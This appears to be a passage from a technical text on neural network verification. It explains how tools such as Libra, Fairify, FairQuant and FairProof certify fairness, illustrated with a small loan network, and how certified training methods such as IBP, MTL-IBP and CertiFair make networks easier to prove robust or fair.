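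## Proving fairness over a whole population of inputs

A local robustness proof covers a small region around one input, where many ReLUs are stable and the network should make the same decision throughout. Dependency fairness has to hold for every possible applicant, so its proof must cover the whole input space, including approvals, refusals and the boundary between them. Far more ReLUs are unstable over such a large set, and comparing two runs doubles their number.

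German Credit, a standard dataset about loan risk, describes each customer with 20 inputs. *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) puts the number of possible customers at more than 435 trillion, too many to check one by one.

Networks also nearly always violate the property for some inputs. Kim and colleagues found violations in all 32 networks they examined. When they gave α,β-CROWN two merged copies of a network, it found counterexamples within seconds and then stopped, because one counterexample is enough to disprove the property. But a network gets the same verdict, "unfair", whether it treats one possible applicant in a billion differently or half of them. Several fairness tools therefore divide the input space into regions and report how much of it they can prove fair.

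### The exact answer for the loan network

The loan network is small enough to solve by hand. An activation pattern records which ReLUs pass their input on and which output zero, and within one pattern the network is linear. Since h1 is never negative, only the sign of h2 matters:

```
h2 ≥ 0:   m = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2 + 0.2s) = 2·x2 − 0.2s
h2 < 0:   m = x1 + x2
```

In the second case, savings are higher than income and therefore above zero, and the network approves everyone. In the first case, it approves only if x2 is greater than 0.1s. With s = 0, it therefore refuses only applicants without savings. With s = 1, h2 is at least 0.1 for everyone with savings of up to 0.1, so the first case applies and the network refuses them all.

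The decision thus depends on s exactly when savings are above 0 and at most 0.1. This strip covers 10% of the unit square of incomes and savings, and the other 90% is fair. Applicants with savings of exactly 0 belong to the fair part, since the network refuses them either way, but they form a line with no area, so they don't affect these percentages.

Larger networks have too many activation patterns to list like this.

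### Libra

Libra, the 2020 tool by Caterina Urban, Maria Christakis, Valentin Wüstholz and Fuyuan Zhang, uses bounds that take little compute to divide the input space into regions with few activation patterns, then analyses each region exactly. *Reduced Products of Abstract Domains for Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Mazzucato and Urban, 2021) describes this procedure and an improved version of it.

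Libra first runs a forward analysis over the whole input space to bound the value of every neuron. If the bounds show that everyone in a region gets the same decision, the region is fair and needs no further analysis. In the loan network, interval bounds are enough to show this for the region where income is at most 0.5 and savings are at least 0.5. There, h1 is at least 0.5 and h2 is at most 0.2, so the margin is at least 0.3 for both values of s.

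For any other region, Libra counts the unstable ReLUs. If there are more than a chosen limit U, it halves the region along a randomly chosen unprotected input and tries again on both halves. It never cuts along a protected input, so both versions of an applicant stay in the same region. Regions with at most U unstable ReLUs go on to the exact analysis. If a region has shrunk to a minimum width L and still has more than U, Libra reports it as not analysed.

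With U = 1, the whole unit square of the loan network goes straight to the exact analysis, because only h2 is unstable. With U = 0 and L = 0.25, Libra would have to leave out the corner where income and savings are both below 0.25. Smaller regions would shrink the excluded area but never eliminate it, because every region includes both values of s. For an applicant with income 0.02 and savings 0.05, h2 is −0.03 with s = 0 and 0.17 with s = 1, so h2 is unstable in any region containing that applicant.

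Several regions often share an activation pattern, so the 2020 version of Libra groups them. It also merges patterns that fix more ReLUs into patterns that fix fewer, then runs the exact analysis once per group.

The exact analysis works backwards from the output. It describes each decision by a linear inequality, such as m > 0 for approval, and traces it back through the layers. At a stable ReLU there is one case to follow, and at an unstable ReLU there are two, so the work can double with every unstable ReLU that U allows. The result is a list of polyhedra (sets bounded by linear inequalities) for each decision, which together contain exactly the inputs that lead to it. For the loan network, the lists are:

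```
approved:   h2 ≥ 0  and  2·x2 − 0.2s > 0
            h2 < 0  and  x1 + x2 > 0

refused:    h2 ≥ 0  and  2·x2 − 0.2s ≤ 0
```

Libra then drops the protected attribute s. An income and savings pair stays in the approved set if the network approves it for at least one value of s, and in the refused set if the network refuses it for at least one value. The approved set becomes x2 > 0 and the refused set x2 ≤ 0.1. They overlap where 0 < x2 ≤ 0.1, which is the biased strip. The backward analysis adds no extra points, so an overlap always means real bias. If the sets don't overlap, the region is fair.

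Libra estimates the size of a biased region by drawing a box around it, so the share it reports can be too high. In the loan network, the biased strip is itself a box, so the reported 10% is exact.

### Combining several kinds of bounds

Tighter forward bounds leave fewer ReLUs unstable, so Libra can analyse more of the input space within the same limits. The 2020 version offered intervals, DeepPoly and a symbolic method that expresses each neuron as a linear formula in the inputs and earlier unstable ReLUs. Mazzucato and Urban added bounds from another verifier, Neurify, and a reduced product, which runs several methods together.

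In a reduced product, the methods share their numerical bounds and each continues with the tightest. Suppose one method gives a neuron the range [−2, 4] and another gives [−1, 5]. Both can then use [−1, 4]. With this shared range, the line that bounds the ReLU from above is 0.80 too high at zero, compared with 1.33 for the first range and 0.83 for the second. Later layers start from tighter bounds than either method would have produced alone.

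Mazzucato and Urban tested this on networks trained on Adult, a dataset of US census records, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The protected attribute was gender. With L = 0.5 and U = 5, Libra could analyse these shares of the input space:

| ReLUs | Hidden layers | Intervals | Symbolic | DeepPoly | Combined | Time (combined) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 of 5 | 96.8% | 98.7% | 98.4% | 99.4% | 4 min 40 s |
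| 12 | 4 of 3 | 69.1% | 76.7% | 66.4% | 77.3% | 2 min 30 s |
| 20 | 4 of 5 | 41.0% | 56.1% | 56.1% | 68.2% | 8 min 9 s |
| 40 | 4 of 10 | 0.4% | 34.7% | 38.7% | 51.2% | 38 min 27 s |
| 45 | 9 of 5 | 1.7% | 43.8% | 51.2% | 55.5% | 6 min 22 s |

These shares include every region analysed, even those found to be biased, so the share proved fair can be smaller. No method was best on every network. On the network with 12 ReLUs, plain intervals did better than DeepPoly, whose lower bound for a ReLU can be negative. Combining the methods added little time on the network with 40 ReLUs, where DeepPoly alone took 37 minutes. The more precise bounds leave fewer regions for the slow backward analysis, which offsets the extra work of computing them. The network's shape also affected the running time. A network with 45 ReLUs in narrow layers took a sixth as long as one with 40 in wider layers.

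Mazzucato and Urban also dropped the grouping by activation pattern. It had avoided some repeated work, but all the bias checks within a group had to run one after another while other processors sat idle. Without the grouping, the backward analysis in one example took 5 minutes instead of 22.

To cover the entire input space of the 20-ReLU network, Libra adjusted its own limits. It began with the strictest setting and alternately raised U by one and halved L wherever a region exceeded the limits, ending at U = 6 and L = 1/64. The combined method then took 6 hours 43 minutes on four processors, or 1 hour 12 minutes on 64. It found bias in about 5% of the input space and proved the rest fair. A run that used the final limits from the start had not finished after six days.

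### Fairify

Fairify, by Biswas and Rajan, divides the input space into parts in advance and passes each part to a constraint solver. It splits every attribute with a wide range into pieces of limited size, and each combination of pieces is one part. This gives 201 parts for German Credit, 510 for Bank Marketing (a dataset on whether bank customers take up a deposit offer) and 16,000 for Adult.

Within one part, many neurons always output zero, and Fairify removes them without changing the network's output in that part. It finds some with interval bounds and others with a separate solver query for each neuron. In the loan network, h2 is at most −0.05 in the part where income is at most 0.25 and savings are at least 0.5, so Fairify would remove h2 there, leaving m = x1 + x2. This formula doesn't include the protected attribute, so the part is fair. Where income is above 0.25 and savings are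 at most 0.25, h2 is always positive, so Fairify would remove only its ReLU. That leaves m = 2·x2 − 0.2s, and the solver would find a counterexample, such as savings of 0.05.

The solver, Z3, receives two copies of the pruned network and searches for two people who differ only in protected attributes but get different decisions. If it finds no answer within 100 seconds, Fairify prunes further by running the network on 1,000 simulated inputs and removing neurons that never activate and whose values are small relative to the others. This second kind of pruning can change outputs, so any later proof applies only to the pruned network. Biswas and Rajan suggest using the pruned network in place of the original, and they measured no loss of accuracy.

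Biswas and Rajan tested Fairify on 25 networks with at most 300 hidden neurons, 16 of them from Kaggle, a website where people share data analyses. Without pruning, Z3 settled only one network in 30 hours. Fairify found counterexamples for 19 networks within half an hour each, and for three more with smaller parts of the input space and a limit of one hour. The other three remained undecided, so Fairify proved no network fair over its whole input space. When they let the two people differ in one further attribute, such as marital status, Fairify also found violations in most networks.

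Most of these runs examined only a small fraction of the input space. On the twelve Adult networks, Fairify reached less than 5% of the parts in half an hour. Networks with the same verdict can also differ greatly. Fairify examined all 201 parts for two of the German Credit networks and found both networks unfair, but one had counterexamples in 2 parts and the other in 195. Even a count of 195 parts is hard to interpret, because a part with one counterexample may contain billions of possible customers whom the network treats fairly.

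### FairQuant

Kim and colleagues replaced the solver with linear bounds and made the share of the input space the main result. For each region, FairQuant bounds the margin once with s = 0 and once with s = 1, and then compares the two ranges with zero:

```
both above 0, or both below 0:     fair for everyone in the region
one above 0, the other below 0:    unfair for everyone in the region
anything else:                     undecided, so cut the region in half
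```

The method splits a region along the input that seems to affect the output most. It estimates this effect by multiplying the width of the input's range by the slope of the output, averaged over the two runs. The regions don't overlap, so adding up their sizes gives the shares of the input space that are certified fair, falsified (unfair for everyone) and undecided. The bounds are sound, so at least the certified share is fair and at least the falsified share is unfair.

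To keep the loan example short, suppose FairQuant only ever cuts savings. The linear bounds prove the regions from 0.5 to 1, from 0.25 to 0.5 and from 0.125 to 0.25 fair without cutting income at all. After it cuts the rest into slices 1/32 wide, the results are:

| Savings | Margin with s = 0 | Margin with s = 1 | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.03125 | not provably above 0 | below 0 | undecided | 3.125% |
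| 0.03125 to 0.09375 | above 0 | below 0 | unfair | 6.25% |
| 0.09375 to 0.125 | above 0 | −0.0125 to 0.05 | undecided | 3.125% |
| 0.125 to 1 | above 0 | above 0 | fair | 87.5% |

The two undecided slices contain the edges of the biased strip, at 0 and 0.1. Each further round of cuts halves the undecided share, and the other two shares approach 90% and 10%.

In a real network, the edges of the biased regions run through many dimensions, and cutting leaves many small regions along them. To limit the work, FairQuant samples up to ten inputs from each undecided region after 15 cuts and stops cutting that region if any of the inputs is a counterexample. It stops after 20 cuts regardless.

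Kim and colleagues tested FairQuant on Fairify's 25 networks and on seven new ones trained on COMPAS, a dataset about the risk that defendants reoffend, with race as the protected attribute. Fairify and FairQuant both had 30 minutes per network. Here is a selection of the results:

| Dataset and hidden neurons | Fairify: fair | FairQuant: fair | Unfair | Undecided | FairQuant's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
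| Bank Marketing, 18 | 69.4% | 96.4% | 0 | 3.6% | 0.4 s |
| Bank Marketing, 300 | 3.7% | 87.0% | 0 | 13.0% | 71 s |
| German Credit, 10 | 99.0% | 99.7% | 0 | 0.3% | 0.3 s |
| German Credit, 50 | 0 | 32.7% | 0 | 67.3% | 10 s |
| Adult, 12 | 0.6% | 91.1% | 0 | 8.9% | 3.5 s |
| Adult, 128 | 0 | 19.1% | 0 | 80.9% | 4 min |
| COMPAS, 10,000 | 0 (out of memory) | 97.6% | 2.4% | 0 | 101 s |

FairQuant can report zero in the "unfair" column even when it has found counterexamples, because it counts a region as unfair only if changing the protected attribute changes the decision for everyone in it. If it finds a counterexample in a region at a depth of 15 cuts, it leaves the whole region undecided. On the Adult network with 128 neurons, it found 71,012 counterexamples, but the result shows only that the unfair share of the input space is above zero and at most 80.9%. More cuts would narrow this range,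 and the slowest network took only eight of the 30 minutes allowed.

The largest network in the table has one of the best results. COMPAS has only 6 inputs, compared with 13 for Adult and 20 for German Credit, so a few cuts make every range narrow. FairQuant left nothing undecided on any of the seven COMPAS networks. The number of inputs and the position of the biased regions seem to matter more to this method than the number of neurons. A second version of the work, *FairQuant Certifying and Quantifying Fairness of Deep Neural Networks*, covers five datasets instead of four.

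The benchmark also includes Libra's Adult network with 20 ReLUs, again with gender as the protected attribute. FairQuant certified 87.7% of the input space in 5 seconds and left 12.3% undecided. Libra took over an hour on 64 processors, but it certified about 95% and left nothing undecided. The two tools may encode the census attributes differently, so their percentages need not match exactly. Still, the comparison suggests running FairQuant first and using an exact analysis only on the inputs it leaves undecided.

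Exact solvers have improved too. Xie, Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier fairness certification was sound but not complete. Kim and colleagues report that Xie and Zhang's tool, DeepGemini, builds on the verifier Marabou, outperforms Libra and has handled networks with up to about 250 hidden neurons. In 2024, Anne Tumlin and colleagues added fairness checks to NNV, a general verifier for neural networks. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) aims to repair unfair networks with a guarantee.

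### Shares of the input space and shares of people

The percentage of the input space that is fair measures volume, so it gives every combination of inputs the same weight, including combinations that hardly anyone has. A network that is fair on 90% of the space may therefore treat more or less than 90% of people fairly. One of Fairify's counterexamples on Adult is a pair of 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week. Their region of the input space covers people in their eighties who work between 51 and 60 hours, and it counts as much as an equally large region full of ordinary workers.

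The share of applicants who fall in the loan network's biased strip can be larger or smaller than the strip's share of the volume. Suppose low savings are more common among the bank's applicants, so that the share of applicants with savings above t is (1 − t)². Then 1 − 0.9² = 19% of applicants fall in the strip, almost twice its share of the volume. If the bank only takes applications from people with savings of at least 0.2, no applicants fall in the strip.

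Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their percentages assume evenly spread inputs, and they say the method extends easily to other distributions. Under another distribution, the proofs for the individual regions stay valid and only each region's weight changes. If the inputs are independent, that weight is the product of the shares for the separate inputs. But age, education and income are not independent, so the weights require a joint distribution of all the inputs, which is much harder to estimate than the separate shares.

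A bank can test the network on people already in its records without a verifier. It can run the network twice on each person, once with each value of s, and count how often the decision changes. A proof is useful for people who aren't in the records.

FairSquare, which Aws Albarghouthi, Loris D'Antoni, Samuel Drews and Aditya Nori published in 2017, tries to prove group fairness over a population that the user describes with a small program. This program, called the population model, generates random applicants, for example by first drawing s and then drawing savings from a distribution that depends on s. FairSquare then tries to prove a property such as the approval rate for s = 1 being at least 80% of the rate for s = 0.

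It does this by looking for boxes of applicants who all get the same decision and adding up their probabilities. Suppose savings follow the distribution above in both groups. The approval rate for s = 0 is again 100%. For s = 1, the box with savings above 0.125 contains only approvals and has a probability of 0.875² = 76.6%. The box with savings up to 0.09375 contains only refusals and has a probability of 17.9%. The approval rate for s = 1 therefore lies between 76.6% and 82.1%, so it could be above or below 80%. Extending the first box down to savings of 0.102 raises the lower bound to 80.6%, which proves the property. The true rate is 81%.

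Finding such boxes becomes slow as the number of inputs and neurons grows. In 2019, Osbert Bastani, Xin Zhang and Armando Solar-Lezama proposed drawing random applicants from the population model and counting decisions instead. With 10,000 applicants, the chance that the observed approval rate differs from the true rate under that model by more than 2 percentage points is below 0.1%. The method works for networks of any size because it only runs the network, but its conclusion has a small chance of being wrong. Justicia, by Bishwamittra Ghosh and colleagues, turns the calculation into a satisfiability problem with random variables.

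All three methods stop assuming that inputs are evenly spread and instead make an assumption that can be compared with real data, but their results concern group fairness, not the treatment of individuals.

### Proving fairness without revealing the weights

Libra, Fairify and FairQuant all need the network's weights, which a bank will usually want to keep secret. Customers would then have to trust the bank's own report, and the bank could verify one network and use another. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) addresses both problems with cryptography.

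Before it uses the network, the bank publishes a commitment, a short string that reveals nothing about the weights but prevents the bank from substituting different ones later. A customer who applies for a loan receives the decision, a fairness certificate and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation on secret data was correct without revealing the data. The customer checks the proof against the commitment. This check also confirms that the bank used the same network as for everyone else.

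The certificate for that one customer is a number ε such that the decision stays the same for everyone whose unprotected inputs are within a straight-line distance ε of the customer's, whatever their protected attributes. To compute it, FairProof sets s to each possible value in turn, measures the distance to the decision boundary and takes the smallest distance. For the applicant with income 0.6 and savings 0.3, the distance is 0.3 with s = 0 and 0.2 with s = 1, so ε is 0.2.

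Taking the smallest distance is valid only if the customer gets the same decision for both values of s. A customer with income 0.6 and savings 0.05 is 0.05 from the boundary in both cases, but is approved with s = 0 and refused with s = 1. The smallest distance is 0.05, even though no positive ε is correct. A sound certificate must also compare the two decisions, a step Yadav and colleagues don't mention when they explain how they reduce fairness to robustness.

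FairProof finds the distances by adapting an existing algorithm, GeoCert. The network's activation patterns divide the input space into polytopes, regions with flat faces. GeoCert starts in the customer's polytope and keeps crossing the nearest face it has not yet crossed, until that face lies on the decision boundary. Computing the exact distance to a face requires an optimisation solver, and proving the solver's work cryptographically would take too much computation, so FairProof uses the distance to the whole plane that contains the face. This distance requires only simple arithmetic and is never larger than the exact one, so the certificate is conservative. The zero-knowledge proof covers each step of the search, showing for example that the first polytope contains the customer and that each face was the nearest one left.

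Yadav and colleagues tested networks with two hidden layers and 6 to 10 hidden neurons in total. On German Credit, one certificate took about 1.17 minutes to produce and was 43.5 kilobytes. Customers can check such proofs in seconds. The number of faces grows quickly as the network gets larger, so they acknowledge that the method may not be practical for very large models and suggest verifying only the last layers.

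A customer close to the decision boundary gets a small ε even from a network that ignores s completely, so a small ε does not necessarily indicate unfairness. In one experiment, Yadav and colleagues compared networks trained with more and less regularisation, which penalises large weights. They treated the less regularised networks as the unfair ones, because earlier research had linked overfitting to unfairness, and these networks did get lower ε values on 100 test customers. But regularisation also tends to smooth a network and move its decision boundary away from the data, which could raise ε without making the network fairer.

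The certificates also don't establish fairness across the population. Each covers only the area around one customer's point, so nobody outside the bank learns what share of applicants would get a different decision if s changed. A bank could give a good certificate to every customer with savings above 0.3 while its network discriminated against everyone with savings below 0.1.

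## Training a network whose properties can be proved

At ε = 0.2, intervals could not prove that the loan network approves every applicant in the region around (0.6, 0.3), although it does. The previous sections dealt with such failures by using better verifiers. Developers can also train the network to be easier to verify. Researchers call this certified training.

### Why ordinary training makes proofs difficult

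Ordinary training adjusts the weights until the network answers the examples correctly, but does nothing to keep the bounds narrow. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the interval rule in a form that shows how quickly the bounds widen. If the inputs to an affine layer lie within a radius r of their centres, the outputs lie within |W|·r of theirs, where |W| is the table of weights without its minus signs. Because |W| has no negative entries, weights that partly cancel in the network all add to the radius. If every neuron has 100 inputs with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, each layer makes the radius ten times larger, and after five layers it is 100,000 times larger, unless ReLUs cut off part of the ranges.

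Tighter bounds and branch-and-bound search help, but large ordinary networks have too many unstable ReLUs for these methods to handle. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) notes that verifiers can prove robustness for only a small percentage of the images on which attacks fail.

Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, makes attacks much less successful but leaves the network hard to verify. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the gap with ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The best network they cite reached 57.70% accuracy under attack at ε = 4/255. The best verified accuracy was 9.54%, at the much smaller ε of 1/255 and on a reduced version of the images.

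### Putting the bounds into the loss

Training minimises a loss, a number that is high when the network does badly on an example. For a classifier with two classes, the usual loss (cross-entropy) depends only on the margin m of the correct class:

```
loss = ln(1 + e^(−m))
```

For the applicant at (0.6, 0.3) with s = 0, whom the bank wants to approve, there are three margins to choose from at ε = 0.2:

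```
at the applicant itself:        m = 0.6     loss = 0.44
at the worst point nearby:      m = 0.2     loss = 0.60
interval lower bound:           m = −0.2    loss = 0.80
```

Ordinary training minimizes the loss on each training input. Adversarial training tries to minimize the worst-case loss over all allowed changes to that input, but its attack may miss the worst point and so underestimate the loss. Certified training minimizes the verified loss, an upper bound on the worst-case loss. With more than two classes, the verifier computes a lower bound zi on the correct class's lead over each rival i, and the verified loss is ln(1 + Σ e^(−zi)).

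Training uses the gradient of the verified loss to change the weights so that the *bound* improves. Software can compute this gradient because the interval rules consist of additions, multiplications and maxima, which it can differentiate just as it differentiates the network. Matthew Mirman, Timon Gehr and Martin Vechev introduced the idea in 2018 as differentiable abstract interpretation, or DiffAI. It works with any abstract transformer whose output changes smoothly enough with the weights, not only with those for boxes. DiffAI also included hybrid zonotopes, which use intervals for unstable ReLUs and keep track of shared inputs elsewhere. In the same year, Sven Gowal and colleagues published a method for training with plain intervals, called interval bound propagation, or IBP.

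To see the effect on the loan network, let w be the weight of income in both hidden neurons and keep the other weights fixed:

```
h1 = w·x1 + x2
h2 = w·x1 − x2 + 0.2s
```

The original network has w = 1. At the applicant's input, the income terms cancel and the margin is 2·x2 = 0.6, so a small change in w doesn't affect the ordinary loss. The interval bound for ε = 0.2 is (0.4w + 0.1) − (0.8w − 0.1) = 0.2 − 0.4w, which rises as w falls, so certified training reduces w. At w = 0.25 the bound is 0.1, which is positive, so intervals alone are enough to prove the approval.

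With w = 0.25, the network makes the same decision as before for every possible applicant but is easier to analyse. A small drawback is that the applicant's own margin falls from 0.6 to 0.45 and the ordinary loss rises from 0.44 to 0.49.

Starting with the full verified loss makes training unstable, so Gowal and colleagues phased it in:

```
loss = κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (verified loss)
```

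κ falls from 1 to 0 while ε rises from 0 to its target, over hundreds of passes through the data. In 2021, Zhouxing Shi and colleagues shortened this phase with better starting weights and extra layers that rescale the neurons' values.

### Mixing attacks with intervals

Networks trained on the verified loss alone are easy to verify but make many more mistakes on ordinary images. Current methods therefore combine an attack, whose loss is too low, with an interval bound, whose loss is too high. De Palma and colleagues' MTL-IBP (the letters stand for multi-task learning) takes a weighted average:

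```
loss = (1 − α) · (loss at the attacked input) + α · (verified loss)
```

For the loan applicant, α = 0.25 gives 0.75 · 0.60 + 0.25 · 0.80 = 0.65. Setting α = 0 gives adversarial training, and setting α = 1 gives interval training.

An earlier method called SABR shrinks the box instead. It finds an attack and computes interval bounds for a small box that contains the attack. In the loan example, the attack lowers savings to 0.1. A box half as wide as the full region could cover incomes from 0.5 to 0.7 and savings from 0.1 to 0.3. Its interval bound on the margin is 0, so the loss is 0.69, again between the two extremes.

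Neither loss is a sound bound for the whole region, but neither has to be, because the loss is used to find good weights and a sound verifier checks each input after training. The choice of α depends on that verifier. A small α preserves more of the ordinary accuracy, but proving properties of the network then requires branch and bound. With a large α, bounds that take little compute are enough.

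De Palma and colleagues found in their experiments that being able to move the loss all the way from the attack to the interval bound with one setting mattered more than the exact formula. The best α was not necessarily the one whose loss came closest to the true worst case.

### Why loose intervals often train better

Intervals are the loosest of the bounding methods in this field, so it would seem better to train with DeepZ or DeepPoly. The results go the other way. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same network for handwritten digits with different bounds. They also measured the tightness of each method on an ordinarily trained network, by adding up how much it could certify as ε increased:

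| Bounds used in training | Tightness on an ordinary network | Certified at ε = 0.3 after training |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| Hybrid zonotopes | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN or DeepPoly | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Jovanović and colleagues proved that if training always found the best possible weights, a strictly tighter method could never do worse than a looser one. Hybrid zonotopes are strictly tighter than intervals but still did worse, so training with them must have failed to find the best weights.

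Part of the trouble is that some losses jump. Suppose a neuron's input h ranges from b − 1 to b + 1, where b is its bias. DeepPoly uses 0 as the lower line for the ReLU if b is zero or negative, and h if b is positive. The lower bound on the neuron's output is therefore 0 at b = 0 but almost −1 when b is slightly positive. A gradient computed just before the jump does not reflect it. CROWN-IBP and hybrid zonotopes also have jumps, whereas the interval bound stays at 0 here and changes continuously.

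DeepZ's loss has no such jumps, but it is very sensitive to the weights. The slope u/(u − l) is a ratio of two quantities that both depend on the weights, and back-substitution multiplies such ratios from layer to layer. A small step can then change the loss in a way the gradient didn't predict. When Jovanović and colleagues tried to fix these weaknesses, improving one property often harmed another. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) smooths the loss so that training can use tighter bounds.

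Loose intervals also matter less after training with intervals than the middle column suggests, because that column describes an ordinary network. Training with intervals moves the weights towards values for which intervals are fairly tight. In the loan example, the interval bound was 0.4 below the true minimum at w = 1 but only 0.1 below it at w = 0.25.

### The cost in accuracy

The 2026 verification contest included six networks trained with MTL-IBP. They classify photographs from CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes and images of 32 by 32 pixels, and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and images of 64 by 64. All are convolutional networks of the same basic design, called CNN-7, in a normal and a wider version. Ladner and colleagues give the results of running α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. The last column adds the timeouts to the certified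 images, to show the highest certified accuracy that a perfect verifier could find:

| Data and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Certified at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 | 35.92% |
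| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 | 32.36% |

Ordinary networks had passed 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2021, according to Mirman and colleagues. The standard accuracy of networks with certified training is therefore more than 11 percentage points lower at ε = 2/255 and about 38 points lower at 8/255. On TinyImageNet, ordinary networks commonly classify more than half of the images correctly. These comparisons somewhat overstate the effect of the training method, since the best ordinary networks also have larger and more modern designs.

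Some of the loss of accuracy comes from robustness itself, because adversarial training also lowers standard accuracy. A network that must give the same answer throughout a ball can't use fine details that vary within it, even if they help to tell a cat from a dog. The interval bound also penalises large weights, even where their effects would cancel in the real network, as w did in the loan example. The loan decisions stayed the same after the change, but a network that needs many precise cancellations to recognise an object may lose some of them. Both effects grow with ε.

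In total, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 images (4.99%). Almost half of these timeouts came from the wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255. Its certified accuracy is nearly six points below that of the normal version, but it could still be the more robust of the two because the verifier left so many images undecided.

Verification also takes a lot of computing time. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) needed 1,311 hours to verify their selection of MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Reducing the limit per image from 1,000 to 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours without changing which settings performed best. They argue that researchers should train networks that are quick to verify instead of continually raising the time limit.

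Kaulen and colleagues object mainly to the usual way of comparing methods. Every method can trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy, so one pair of numbers is little evidence of which method is better. They searched automatically for each method's best trade-offs. At small ε, SABR tended to give higher standard accuracy, and MTL-IBP tended to certify more images. At the larger ε of 8/255, where progress has stalled, the differences were modest, and even plain interval training from 2018 supplied some of the best trade-offs.

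Kaulen and colleagues also found that many researchers choose their settings by looking at results on the test set, which makes the final scores too high. They did the same in their main comparison so that their numbers would be comparable with earlier ones. When they chose the settings on separate images, the results were worse in every case. Kaulen also supplied the contest's six networks, which were built with the same software library, so the accuracies of those networks may be slightly too high as well.

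### What intervals can prove in principle

It is natural to ask whether intervals are simply too crude for accurate networks. In 2020, Maximilian Baader, Matthew Mirman and Martin Vechev proved that suitable ReLU networks exist. Zi Wang, Aws Albarghouthi, Gautam Prakriya and Somesh Jha extended the result in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2022). For any continuous function f on a bounded region and any error δ > 0, there is a network whose interval bounds are nearly exact on every box B:

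```
interval bounds on B  ⊆  [ (minimum of f on B) − δ,  (maximum of f on B) + δ ]
```

This is stronger than the classical theorem that networks can approximate any continuous function, because it also covers the analysis.

The impossibility theorem by Mirman and colleagues seems to contradict it. They consider three points on a line, −2, 0 and 2, with the outer two in the negative class and the middle one in the positive class. The classes meet halfway, at −1 and 1. No single ReLU network of any size lets interval analysis prove the correct class within ε of all three points for *every* ε below 1.

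The proof starts from the fact that such a network would have to output exactly 0 at −1 and at 1, where its sign changes. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a ReLU network has the same output at two points, interval analysis of some slightly smaller interval strictly between them gives output bounds that include that value. Some interval inside (−1, 1) therefore has output bounds that include 0, so interval analysis can't prove that the output is positive there, even if it is.

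The two theorems are compatible because one lets the network depend on ε, while the other rules out a single network that works for every ε below 1. Take f(x) = 1 − |x|, which has the correct sign around all three points. For ε = 0.9, f is at least 0.1 around the middle point and at most −0.1 around the outer two. A network whose interval bounds are within δ = 0.05 of the exact range of f can therefore be proved correct around all three. For ε = 0.96, f can be as low as 0.04, which is less than δ, so this proof no longer works, but another network with a smaller δ will do.

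The number of layers also matters. Mirman and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer fails even at a fixed ε if the line has enough points of alternating class; at ε = 0.5, nine are enough. They report that Wang and colleagues found two hidden layers to be enough for the existence result.

Mirman and colleagues use their theorems to explain why certified accuracies are low in practice. The three-point theorem supports this only weakly, because it concerns balls that grow until they touch, and the usual ε of 2/255 or 8/255 is far smaller than half the distance between typical photographs of different classes. The existence theorem is also of limited practical use, because it doesn't guarantee that the network has a manageable size or that training will find it. Wang and colleagues proved that converting an arbitrary network into one that suits interval analysis is NP-hard.

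### Training for fairness

The same approach works for fairness if the loss contains a bound on unequal treatment. Khedr and Shoukry's CertiFair uses the pair of network copies from the section on specifications. If f(x) is the network's score for person x, the loss is:

```
(1 − λ) · (ordinary loss) + λ · (upper bound on |f(x) − f(x')|)
```

In their derivation, Khedr and Shoukry let the bound cover all pairs of people, including pairs who are not similar. They point out that a bound of zero would prove the network fair, but it would also mean that everyone gets the same score. The loss only pushes the network towards fairness, and the guarantee comes from a complete verifier that checks the network after training.

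They divided the inputs into partitions, one for each combination of categorical attributes, and counted the partitions without a counterexample. These are the results for dependency fairness, on networks with two hidden layers of 20 or 30 neurons:

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, CertiFair | Proved fair, ordinary | Proved fair, CertiFair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84.55% | 82.33% | 1.77% | 97.86% |
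| German Credit | 75.30% | 72.66% | 14.81% | 92.59% |
| COMPAS | 68.30% | 65.08% | 47.22% | 100% |
| Law School | 87.60% | 84.90% | 34.16% | 70.10% |

Only the COMPAS network has a proof for the entire input space, while the others have proofs for the stated share of partitions. A larger λ can raise that share, but it can also lower accuracy. On German Credit, reaching 100% lowered accuracy to 66.33% under a stricter property that also compares people with slightly different numerical attributes. About 70% of the customers in that dataset are good risks, so approving everyone would be about as accurate.

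CertiFair also has a local version, which bounds the loss for people similar to each training example. On Law School, this version did better, with 86.45% of partitions proved fair and an accuracy of 86.69%. In one test on Adult, however, Khedr and Shoukry's verifier found no violation near the training data but proved only 65.98% of the partitions fair.

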